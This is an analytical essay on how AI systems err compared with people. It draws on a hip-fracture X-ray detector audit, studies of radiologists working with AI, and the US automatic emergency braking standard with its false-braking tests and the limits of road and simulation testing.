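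The two positions are partly compatible, because a regulator can restrict where a fleet drives without banning it entirely. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway errors an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned the cars from freeways, but it still allowed them on city streets, where the evidence of benefit comes from. Total harm is the better test of whether the cars should be on the road at all, while the kind of error matters more in deciding where they may drive and what police and road crews need to know about them.

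Neither side can yet compare Waymo with human drivers on the errors in the recalls. That would require counting how often its cars meet a closed lane or an officer directing traffic and how often they respond incorrectly, then getting the same two numbers for human drivers.

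## A hip-fracture detector and the radiologists it outperformed

Comparing a machine's errors with a competent person's is easier in radiology than on the road, because several people can read the same X-ray and surgery often shows later who was right. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues made this comparison for broken hips in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022). Their network outperformed all five radiologists it was tested against, but it missed a badly displaced fracture that a radiologist would normally spot easily.

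### The films and the readers

A hip fracture is a break near the top of the thigh bone. Up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture get no diagnosis from the first X-ray and need further scans, and only about a third of those turn out to have a fracture. Delayed treatment is associated with longer hospital stays and more deaths, so the researchers wanted software that would give emergency doctors a firm answer from the first X-ray.

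The researchers trained a convolutional network on 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 11% of them with a fracture. They left out hips with metal implants. For the test, they randomly drew 200 fractured and 200 intact hips from emergency patients whose films the network had never processed. They used reports, later scans and surgical records to determine which hips were fractured. Surgeons had operated on 91% of the fractures in the pool they drew from, so these labels are more reliable than another radiologist's opinion would be.

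Five radiologists, three of them bone and joint specialists, read the 400 films on diagnostic monitors without clinical information about the patients. They could answer "definitely fracture", "no fracture" or one of two uncertain options that included a request for more imaging. The researchers counted only "definitely fracture" as a detection, because an uncertain answer leads to the delay they wanted to avoid.

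### How large the lead was

The network gave each hip a score, and a score above 0.62 counted as a fracture. It found 191 of the 200 fractures, a sensitivity of 95.5%, and cleared 199 of the 200 intact hips, a specificity of 99.5%. No radiologist exceeded 94.5% sensitivity or 97.5% specificity.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen intact hip, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.988 to 0.999) and the radiologists' was 0.969 (0.960 to 0.978). Because radiologists give verdicts rather than scores, the researchers estimated their AUC by fitting one curve to the five readers' results.

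The network's lead over the radiologists shrank by about two thirds when the researchers also counted uncertain fracture answers as detections, which raised the radiologists' AUC to 0.985 (0.958 to 1.000). Much of the network's advantage therefore came from giving a definite result on films where a radiologist would have asked for another scan. A definite result is still useful in an emergency department, where treatment often starts before a radiologist has reported on the film. Five doctors who were not radiologists, reading on ordinary monitors, had an AUC of 0.902.

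About 14% of the hips in the emergency pool had a fracture. At that rate the network would miss about 8 fractures in every 1,000 hips and raise about 8 false alarms, so around 94% of its alarms would be right. Emergency braking cannot easily match that percentage, because real emergencies are much rarer in driving than fractures were in this pool.

### The same threshold at another hospital

The researchers then ran the network, unchanged, on 81 films from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUC remained high, at 0.980 (0.931 to 1.000), but with the threshold still at 0.62, the network found only 30 of the 40 fractures. Given the small sample, its true sensitivity there was probably between 60 and 86%, which the researchers judged too low for clinical use. To get sensitivity back above 95%, they had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which also produced five false alarms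 among the 41 intact hips.

In a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the article, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2022) wrote that the group had no "reasonable explanation" and that a model with a stable AUC should also have a fairly stable sensitivity. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score at Stanford were a thousandth of what it would have been in Adelaide, the AUC would be identical and no hip would reach 0.62. Something about the Stanford films, perhaps the X-ray machines or the image processing, probably lowered the scores.

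The scores in a car's software could shift in the same way with a new camera or in a country with different roads. A carmaker therefore has to check the threshold under the new conditions, even if its network separates vehicles from shadows as well as before. For the hip-fracture detector, 81 labelled films were enough to reveal the problem.

### What the audit found

The group also audited the network for unexpected behaviour. They compared its AUC with the radiologists' by age, sex and fracture type. The network's AUC was higher in every category except the nine subtlest fractures, where it was 0.964 against the radiologists' 0.982, so this comparison gave little cause for concern.

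A radiologist then reviewed the network's ten errors and noticed that several involved misshapen bones. The team went back through all 400 films and found six hips of this kind, with either Paget's disease, which thickens and deforms bone, or a severely deformed head of the thigh bone. The network was wrong on three of the six, missing two fractures and raising its only false alarm of the test. It was wrong on seven of the other 394 films (1.8%).

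The group had only six films, so the true error rate for such hips could be anywhere from about 19 to 81%. The radiologist also defined the group after seeing the errors, which tends to exaggerate the contrast. The researchers said the audit was meant to find possible weaknesses, not to prove them statistically.

The other surprise was that the network missed a displaced fracture, in which the broken pieces had moved well out of line. Heat maps of the image areas that most influenced the network's output offered a possible explanation. The network relied on the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone, which forms part of a smooth arc called Shenton's line. Radiologists check this arc too, but the maps rarely highlighted the outer edge of the neck, even where a fracture had clearly broken it. In the missed film, the displaced pieces formed a plausible unbroken arc, which the network may have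 treated as a sign of an intact hip. This would be a case of shortcut learning, but the researchers cautioned that such maps can mislead and that one error proves little.

They called this kind of error "inhuman". However, the article does not report how the five radiologists read that film. Their AUC was also lower for severely displaced fractures (0.946) than for subtle ones (0.982), an odd result that may come from fitting a curve to only five readers. People also miss obvious things. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) cites an experiment in which about 83% of 24 radiologists failed to notice a gorilla that researchers had placed in a CT scan. Those radiologists had no reason to look for a gorilla, but someone asked whether a hip is broken is looking for what the network missed.

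### How a better average hid the errors

The six unusual hips made up 1.5% of the test. Getting them all right would have raised the network's accuracy only from 97.5% to 98.25%. The displaced fracture accounts for another quarter of a percentage point. Accuracy and AUC also weight every fracture equally, although a missed displaced fracture would alarm a doctor far more than a missed hairline crack.

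Even the breakdown by fracture type did not show that the network had missed a displaced fracture. Its AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. This is possible because a fracture with a score of 0.4, for example, can rank above every intact hip and still fall below the threshold of 0.62.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a worse example. A network that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the network performed worse on patients who still needed a diagnosis than on those doctors had already diagnosed.

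### The audit, step by step

Liu and colleagues published their audit method alongside the hip study, and Oakden-Rayner worked on both. The method starts from the worst mistake a system could make rather than its best performance. They also count a correct answer as an error if the system reached it by a flawed process, because that process makes future errors likely.

The auditor starts by writing down what the system is for, who will use it and which outcomes are unacceptable. The auditor then does a failure modes and effects analysis, an established engineering technique for working out what could go wrong at each point in a process and what would follow. Each possible failure gets a score. In the hip audit, the severity score ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible death), and the frequency score from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The combined score, called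 the risk priority number, only shows which risks to examine first and does not measure safety. Auditors can add a score for how easily staff would notice the failure, but the hip team left it out because most of the failures would have been hard to notice.

After collecting the test data, the model and any earlier evaluations, the auditor examines individual errors, compares subgroups and tries to make the system fail. For example, other researchers showed that the letters marking left and right on a chest X-ray could mislead a Covid-19 detector. Finally, the auditor plans a response. Developers can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its intended use, while a hospital can add human checks, exclude some patients or withdraw the system. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance level and stopping use immediately if the system falls below it.

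The same steps would work for AEB:

| Step | Hip-fracture detector | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use and the unacceptable outcomes | Find fractures on emergency X-rays, speed up admission and avoid extra scans | Brake for imminent collisions; avoid stopping on a clear motorway or hitting a plainly visible vehicle |
| List failures and their consequences | Score each for severity and frequency | Braking for a picture, shadow or bridge; missing a stopped fire truck; a camera out of line after a repair |
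| Examine individual errors | Misshapen bones; one displaced fracture | Every activation without a hazard, and every crash without an activation |
| Compare subgroups | Age, sex, type of fracture, then abnormal bones | Low sun, curves, bridges, printed vehicles, trailers across the lane |
| Test deliberately | Films from another hospital, in a separate test | Drive at printed panels; move shadows and alter vehicles in recorded scenes |
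| Plan the response | Monitor deformed hips and exclude them if the weakness is confirmed | Add a height check, retrain, limit the function or warn drivers |

One false brake per 100,000 km gets a frequency score of 1 for a single driver but 4 for a fleet of a million cars, which would have about 400 false brakes a day. The carmaker is responsible for the whole fleet, so it should use the fleet's score.

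Engineers would also find it harder to learn which decisions were wrong. Scans and surgery eventually show whether a hip was broken, but if a car overlooks a hazard and its driver brakes in time, there may be no record of an error. An auditor could look for these cases in recordings where the driver braked hard and AEB did not activate.

Liu and colleagues want developers to let hospitals run their own cases through a system, even if the hospitals can't see its code. The equivalent for cars would be letting outsiders run recorded drives through the production software.

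### Whether people and newer systems miss the same cases

Commercial fracture detectors now used in hospitals still have trouble with unusual bones. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested one on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, an inherited disease in which bones break easily and look abnormal after repeated healing. The developer had not trained the software specifically for such diseases. It was right on 74.8% of examinations (65.4 to 82.7%), while seven radiologists averaged 83.4% (75.2 to 89.8%). At least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 cases, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. Because the system and disease were different, this does not confirm the Adelaide result, but it is consistent with it.

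Software can be far better than radiologists at detecting subtle fractures in ordinary bones. Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, compared another commercial program with radiologists' routine reports on 197 hip fractures in which the bone had not shifted. The program identified 189, marked six as doubtful and missed two. The radiologists identified 160, marked 22 as doubtful and missed 15, including both that the program missed. Two cases are very few, but if the errors were independent, this overlap would happen less than 1% of the time. Cracks that hardly show on the film are probably hard for both software and radiologists to detect.

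The result was different for chest X-rays. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared a commercial program with one emergency physician on X-rays from 920 patients, using CT scans taken within four hours as the reference. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Finding | Cases | Both found it | Only the program | Only the physician | Both missed it | Both would miss if errors were independent |
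|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 65 | 28 | 31 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Rib fracture | 101 | 34 | 44 | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| Nodule or mass | 98 | 18 | 44 | 14 | 22 | 24 |

For these findings, the physician and the program missed different cases about as often as chance predicts, so each could catch many of the other's misses. The physician had no clinical information, and a radiologist would probably have missed fewer cases.

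The overlap in errors therefore depends on the task. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that each hospital measure this overlap on its own cases before adopting a language model as a second opinion. In their example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many. They suggest rejecting a model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts.

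That test needs a lot of data. At these error rates, a pair whose errors really were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A carmaker measuring how often its software and attentive drivers fail together would need even more data, because driving errors are rarer.

### Whether combining them helps

The simplest way to combine two readers is to count a finding if either one reports it. For collapsed lungs, Damar and Yaman's program found 59 of 65 cases, and this rule would have found 64. But the rule also keeps both readers' false alarms, just as a car that braked on either radar or camera would keep the false alarms of both. Requiring both readers to agree reduces false alarms but misses more cases.

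In Salzmann and colleagues' study, the either-reader rule missed two hip fractures, as many as the program alone. The radiologists contributed by settling the six fractures that the program had marked as doubtful.

These rules combine answers that people and software gave separately. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), a study of bleeding in the brain, calls its simulated combination an "idealized upper bound" because the simulation assumes a doctor who accepts every correct alert and rejects every false one.

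Real readers also do better with software in several tests. In Pauling and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists read the films again with the software's marks at least eight weeks later, and their accuracy rose from 83.4% to 90.7% (83.5 to 95.4%). They improved mainly by marking fewer false fractures, even though the software performed worse than they did. They also found slightly fewer of the 206 real fractures, an average of 159 instead of 165. Part of the gain may have come from practice, since the assisted reading always came second.

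Radiologists can filter out many of an AI's false alarms. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), AI services alone raised 293 false alarms for brain haemorrhage and missed 45 cases, while radiologists who could see AI results raised 4 and missed 12. The comparison does not show how well the radiologists would do without the software.

The evidence is weaker for language models. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis in which teams of clinicians and models did not reliably outperform the better of the two alone. They also describe a trial where the model tended to copy the clinician. When the model answered second, its answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. Such copying removes much of the benefit of pairing two readers who make different errors.

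### Errors that readers do not expect

Radiologists can also make errors by following software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, since good software is wrong far less than 30% of the time, though radiologists may also be less likely to expect rarer errors.

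*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports a milder result, in which readers' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects held at any error rate, the feedback would help on average as long as the software was right more than about a quarter of the time. Patients whose films it got wrong would still be more likely to be misdiagnosed than if the reader had received no feedback.

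Warnings and training have not solved this problem. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In a randomised trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, incorrect recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they had received 20 hours of training in using AI.

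Doctors who read a case correctly may still follow a wrong AI estimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports that when trainees in breast imaging classified a case correctly but the AI's estimate was wrong, they changed the patient's management to fit the AI in 19.4% of cases.

None of these experiments directly compares strange errors with humanlike ones, but two films from Pauling and colleagues suggest that the form of the error matters. In one, the software marked a fracture at the growth plate of an unbroken thigh bone, and none of the seven radiologists followed it. In the other, it missed three real fractures, and some radiologists withdrew marks they had correctly made the first time. An expert can quickly dismiss a false mark because it shows where to look, whereas a missed fracture leaves no mark to check.

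A missed displaced fracture would probably do little harm if a doctor had already studied the film, but could do great harm if the doctor relied on the software to choose which films needed attention. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's answer. A driver cannot do that for every object on the road, and when the software misses a stopped truck, it gives the driver no warning to assess.

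## What the US braking standard tests, and what it cannot

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, the first US rule to require automatic emergency braking (AEB) and set a minimum for how well it works. It covers new cars, vans, pickups and SUVs of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). NHTSA cannot study every braking system's errors one by one, so the standard sets tests that these vehicles must pass. Carmakers certify that their vehicles comply, and NHTSA can check by testing them.

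About 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 already had some form of AEB, because 20 carmakers had promised in 2016 to fit it. But the tests for that promise went no faster than 40 km/h, and NHTSA found that the vast majority of crashes happen above that speed.

### When the car must brake

In each test the car approaches a soft mock-up of another car or a pedestrian mannequin. It must warn the driver, brake by itself and not touch the target. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the government's online text of the rule, sets out these scenarios:

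| Target | Speed of the tested car (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80, or 70–100 with the driver braking | Day |
| Car driving at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 with the driver braking | Day |
| Car 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80, with and without the driver braking | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 | Day |
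| Child stepping out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the lane at 5 km/h | 10–65 | Day and dark |

In the tests where the table lists the driver as braking, a robot presses the pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (1 g is 9.8 metres per second squared). The car has to supply the rest of the braking. AEB must also operate at up to 145 km/h towards vehicles and 73 km/h towards pedestrians, but no test measures how well it works above the speeds in the table.

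In the hardest scenario, two cars drive 12 metres apart at 80 km/h, a gap of about half a second, and the one in front brakes at 0.5 g. If the second car can brake at 0.9 g, it has to reach that deceleration within about 1.5 seconds to avoid a crash, and a driver needs roughly that long just to react. NHTSA tested six cars from model year 2023. The best one avoided the car ahead in all the other lead-vehicle tests, but in only two of five runs of this one.

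### A steel plate and a gap between parked cars

Two more tests check that the car does not brake needlessly. Both take place at 80 km/h in daylight, with and without the robot pressing the brake pedal. In one, the car drives towards a flat steel plate, 2.4 metres by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, like those road crews lay over trenches. Such plates are harmless, but some sensors have misread them. In the other, the car drives through a 4.5-metre gap between two parked mock-ups. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to what the driver's braking would produce.

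The product-testing group Consumer Reports wanted the limit to be zero because passengers notice braking of 0.25 g. NHTSA replied that testers cannot easily tell very light braking from the effects of wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and that such braking is unlikely to cause a crash.

Under this limit, a car could in principle stop completely before reaching the plate and still pass. Each run starts 111 metres from the plate, and a car braking steadily at just under 0.25 g would stop from 80 km/h in 101 metres. Tesla's false braking on US highways ranged from roughly 0.15 g to 0.9 g, so the mildest events would have been within the limit. The limit can apply to cruise control as well as AEB, because NHTSA may run the tests with cruise control in any setting.

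### Why a car that brakes for billboards could pass

Li Auto's L9 braked for vans printed on a panel above an expressway, and many of the Tesla complaints described shadows. A car with either fault could pass both tests, because the conditions for a valid run keep most suspected triggers off the track:

| Suspected trigger on real roads | Condition on the test track |
|---|---|
| Billboards and signs | No overhead signs, and nothing within 7.4 m of the car's path except the test objects |
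| Bridges and gantries | The car does not pass under any structure |
| Low sun | No driving towards or away from a sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon |
| Bends | The car drives in a straight line |
| Dips in the road | An even surface with a slope of at most 1% |
| Rain, spray and fog | No precipitation, and nothing in the air that affects visibility |

No test requires a shadow, though one could appear by accident. If the sun were 20 degrees above the horizon and to one side, a parked mock-up would cast a shadow almost 4 metres long into the gap. But the tests can also be run under an overcast sky, which easily provides the required minimum of 2,000 lux.

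NHTSA has good reasons for these conditions. US law requires safety standards to be objective, and a carmaker could fairly complain if its car failed because the light changed. The agency called the two tests "by no means comprehensive" but kept them because they cover known weaknesses of earlier sensors, and a test can stop an old fault from returning.

A few runs also reveal little about occasional errors. A car that braked falsely in one run out of ten would pass all four combinations of scenario and braking about two times in three if each were run once.

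A carmaker whose vehicles pass the tests can still face a recall, because NHTSA can treat excessive false braking as a safety defect. The agency relies on this power for everything the tests leave out. But a defect case starts only after customers have experienced the fault. The Tesla investigation took more than four years and ended without a recall, and the older Honda case has lasted even longer.

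### Whether stopping in time means braking too early

The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. It mainly objects to the rule that the car must not touch the target at all. The carmakers argue that to avoid any contact at high speed, the software has to start braking earlier, when it has less evidence and the driver may still be planning to steer round the obstacle. They expect this to cause more false activations.

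A rough calculation supports part of this. A car that can brake at 9 metres per second squared must start braking for a stopped car at least 0.6 seconds before impact when travelling at 40 km/h, and 1.2 seconds before when travelling at 80 km/h. A driver who swerves 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared needs about 0.9 seconds at any speed. Above roughly 58 km/h, then, a car that doesn't brake until swerving is impossible cannot stop in time. At 80 km/h, AEB must start braking about a third of a second before the driver loses the chance to swerve if it is to avoid a collision.

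NHTSA doubted that swerving is often safer, because it needs an empty adjacent lane and a driver who can control the car at that speed. The period is also short. In the tests above 80 km/h, the driver brakes too, which gives the software some confirmation that the hazard is real, although the software must first have warned the driver early enough.

Honda's example of a false activation was a road that bends left, where a car parked on the right side appears to be straight ahead. NHTSA answered that software can work out the shape of the road and gets better data as the car gets closer. It did not expect well-designed systems to brake falsely and thought carmakers with weaker ones should improve them. That is a fair demand, but it isn't evidence that carmakers can meet it. For well-designed systems, the agency gave no measurements of how false braking on real roads changes as the required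 speed rises.

Carmakers proposed several softer rules:

- Mitsubishi said that hitting a car at 10 km/h was about as safe for the people inside as not hitting it.
- The Alliance wanted to allow contact with pedestrians at up to 25 km/h in tests above 30 km/h, arguing that the risk of serious injury would stay well below 10%.
- Several companies wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in five runs out of seven, as in NHTSA's existing consumer ratings.

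NHTSA rejected all three. It considered hitting a person unacceptable at any speed, and it thought a mature technology should succeed every time under ideal conditions. A car that avoids the target 90% of the time would pass a five-out-of-seven test 97% of the time, but it would pass all seven runs only 48% of the time. Carmakers therefore have to build in a margin. The Alliance pointed to tests in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds, and a car at 80 km/h travels 3.3 metres in that time.

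NHTSA and the carmakers also disagreed about how close existing cars were to meeting the standard. The Alliance argued in its petition that one car passing some of the time did not show that the whole fleet could comply. NHTSA (2024) answered the carmakers' petitions that November and left most of the rule unchanged. It noted that one car had met the requirements without being designed to, and that this car cost less than the market average. It also cited an IIHS finding that the share of vehicles avoiding a stopped car at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% to 56% between model years 2023 and 2024. Both sides' points are sound, but the law allows NHTSA to set standards that force companies to improve their technology, so the agency did not need the whole fleet to comply already.

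### No off switch

Standard 127 prohibits controls whose purpose is to turn AEB off, except in police vehicles. AEB may switch off in some special modes, such as towing, but otherwise it must be fully on whenever the car starts. Honda told a jury in 2026 that drivers who disliked its system could disable it with a button, a choice that buyers of new cars will not have once the standard applies.

The ban stops owners from giving up AEB's protection after one frightening stop. It also makes the quality of the false-activation tests more important, because the owner of a badly tuned car can no longer switch the system off.

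### From 2029 to 2031

The standard took effect in 2024 and gave carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply, with an extra year for small manufacturers. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Alliance filed its court petition on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of government, and that in February the court put the case on hold while the Department of Transportation reviewed the rule. It also reports that on 23 March 2026 the department told the court it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years.

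On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. The 2029 date stands until the agency issues a final rule, although NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound settled. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

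NHTSA now says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The press release gives no test results, so it is hard to judge how far the fleet has fallen behind. The finding is compatible with the IIHS improvement, which came from a daytime scenario at 70 km/h, well below the standard's top speeds. The agency also feared that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore to sell them, according to the notice quoted in *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line.

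The Alliance welcomed the proposal but also wants the requirements changed. Its head, John Bozzella, said that under the current rule cars would brake unpredictably and some models might disappear from the market, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. That figure is weak evidence that the delay is unnecessary, because having AEB is much easier than passing these tests. A stronger objection is that the two-year delay could lead to several hundred more deaths, since NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year. The number would be lower if many cars meet the standard early.

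The proposal would also clarify the permitted test speeds and add a procedure for checking that the car detects its own malfunctions. In its announcement, NHTSA mentions no new false-activation tests but requests data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking. Land Line reports that truck drivers have already told regulators about braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend. The standard does not cover heavy trucks, but a separate rule for them is in preparation.

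### False-reaction tests in Europe

UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe and many other countries, is less strict about contact than the US standard, since it permits some low-speed contact and repeat runs. It covers more situations that could cause false braking. These include a drive between parked cars, as well as bends and turns, where a vehicle outside the car's path can briefly be straight ahead, as in Honda's example. The carmaker must show in an engineering review that the system avoids braking when no collision threatens.

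Porsche suggested that NHTSA adopt these scenarios. The agency agreed that they were relevant to real driving, but replied that it could not test everything and kept its own two scenarios. That answer is weak, because false braking is common on bends and the scenarios already existed. Neither rule includes a test with a printed image of a vehicle or a shadow.

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars star ratings, had no false-activation test when NHTSA consulted the industry in 2023. The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' association, said this was because a carmaker could program a car to pass any particular test. That objection would apply equally to tests for missed detections, which Euro NCAP does run. It is a reason to keep the tests varied and partly secret, for example by drawing scenes at random from a large store of recorded drives.

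### Reflective clothing, rain and fog

The standard's pedestrian tests also leave out important conditions. In January 2025 IIHS published a study of three 2023 SUVs, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove at 25 mph in the dark towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in plain dark clothing, a reflective jacket or the reflective strips that road workers wear. The Honda and the Mazda each hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs, while the Subaru hit it in only one.

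Reflective strips help a driver recognise a person at night because they outline the moving limbs. The Honda and the Mazda, however, responded worse to the strips than to ordinary dark clothes. One plausible explanation is that the camera recorded a few bright bars on an almost black shape, and that the training pictures included few people who looked like that. The Subaru's result shows that equipment already on sale can avoid the error.

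Neither drivers nor road workers would expect this error. A worker who puts on reflective clothing is relying on how human eyes work, and cannot know which approaching cars respond differently. Standard 127 would not detect the problem, because its mannequin always wears the same clothes, which have no reflective strips. Its tests in the dark are still valuable, because 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. IIHS tested 114 systems from model year 2023, and only 12 avoided the dummy in every night-time run.

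Rain and fog affect people too, but not in the same way. The German motoring club ADAC tested several recent cars in heavy rain and dense fog, and CommentCaMarche's *Les experts automobiles alertent* reports the ratings without the scores or test speeds:

| ADAC's rating | Makes |
|---|---|
| Convincing | Mercedes |
| Average | Tesla, Nio, Subaru |
| Poor | Volkswagen, BYD |

Some cars did not detect the obstacle in time, and others braked too late or too weakly. Without the numbers, the ratings show only that the makes differ and that the worst were poor. An attentive driver also sees less well in fog, but knows this and slows down. AEB does not choose the car's speed, so it has to work at whatever speed the driver has chosen.

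NHTSA limited its tests to dry weather partly because results vary with the density of rain or fog, and partly because 72% of fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 happened in clear weather and another 14% under cloud. The standard requires a warning lamp when something blocks a sensor or when the system reduces its own performance below the required level. The lamp helps with a dirty camera, but not when the network misreads a reflective strip, because the system has not detected anything wrong.

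The same article mentions a survey in which more than 40% of drivers said they had experienced phantom braking. Rare errors could produce that figure. If a car braked falsely once every 100,000 km on average, 40% of drivers would have experienced it after about 51,000 km, a little over three years of ordinary driving.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

Every test described so far checks for a danger that someone had already thought of. ISO 21448, an international engineering standard published in 2022, covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when no part has failed. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor.

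Engineers who apply ISO 21448 classify driving scenarios by whether they know about the scenario and whether the system behaves safely in it. They try to shrink both the known and unknown unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a known unsafe scenario, they can change the design, restrict where the function works, or warn the driver, and then test the result. They first have to find the unknown ones. After a Li Auto car braked for a printed runner in 2023, that kind of error became known. Once an error is known, engineers look for related cases, as the hip auditors did after the first misread films.

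I. J. Good used an idea of Alan Turing's to develop a way to estimate the chance that the next false activation will have a cause nobody has seen. An engineer sorts the false activations found so far by cause, counts the causes that appeared exactly once, and divides that count by the total number of activations. If 12 causes appeared only once among 200 activations, the estimate is 6%. The estimate holds only for the roads and weather in which the engineer collected the data.

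NHTSA considered replacing the two track tests with a requirement that carmakers keep documents showing they had followed standards such as ISO 21448. Volkswagen and the supplier ZF supported this because engineers prevent most false braking during development. Mitsubishi objected that nobody can predict every false-positive scenario, although ISO 21448 is meant to manage that problem. The agency kept the track tests and decided against requiring the documents, but it can still demand such records in a defect investigation. Consumer Reports and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety had wanted both tests and documents, which seems the better choice because regulators could then check the finished car and see which dangers its engineers had looked for.

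### Simulation

Engineers can test far more scenes in simulation than on a track. If a scene has ten features, such as the sun's height, the car's speed and the position of a billboard, and each has five settings, there are nearly 10 million combinations. Simulating each for 10 seconds in real time would take about 27,000 hours on one computer, or just over a day on 1,000. They can also have the program search for failures by changing a scene step by step in whichever direction makes the car's response worse.

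A simulator can vary only what someone has put into it, so one without billboards will never show that a car brakes for them. Simulated sensor data also has less noise than real data. Volvo assumed perfect sensors when it simulated the Tempe crash, so the simulation tested how the car would respond after detecting the pedestrian, not whether it would detect her.

Replaying real recordings avoids the second limit. An engineer feeds old camera and radar data to new software and notes where it would have braked. This works well for one decision, but once the new software would have acted differently from the recorded car, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the car would have encountered.

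### Three million kilometres without a failure

Driving on real roads is the most direct way to meet unlisted hazards, but it takes a very long time. Suppose false activations happen at random, at an average rate of λ per kilometre. The chance of none in *n* kilometres is e^(−λ*n*). An engineer who has driven *n* kilometres without one can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The upper limit is therefore

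λ = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes falsely less than once per million km, a carmaker needs 3 million km of driving without a false activation. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Twenty test cars that each cover 500 km a day would need 300 days. If one false activation occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million km.

A good car can also fail by chance. One that brakes falsely once every 2 million km, half the acceptable rate, has only a 22% chance of completing the 3 million km without a false braking event. At one event per 10 million km, the chance is 74%.

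How well a test measures missed detections depends on how many emergencies it includes. Zero misses in 300 emergencies shows a miss rate below 1%. If real emergencies occur once every 100,000 km, a car would have to drive 30 million km to meet 300 of them, but a test track can stage that many in weeks. Track tests therefore measure missed detections well in known scenarios. They are much worse at measuring false activations, which any ordinary object beside the road can trigger.

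In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same arithmetic to road deaths. The US had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. Waymo's cars had covered almost that distance by June 2026, but over several years and many versions of the software.

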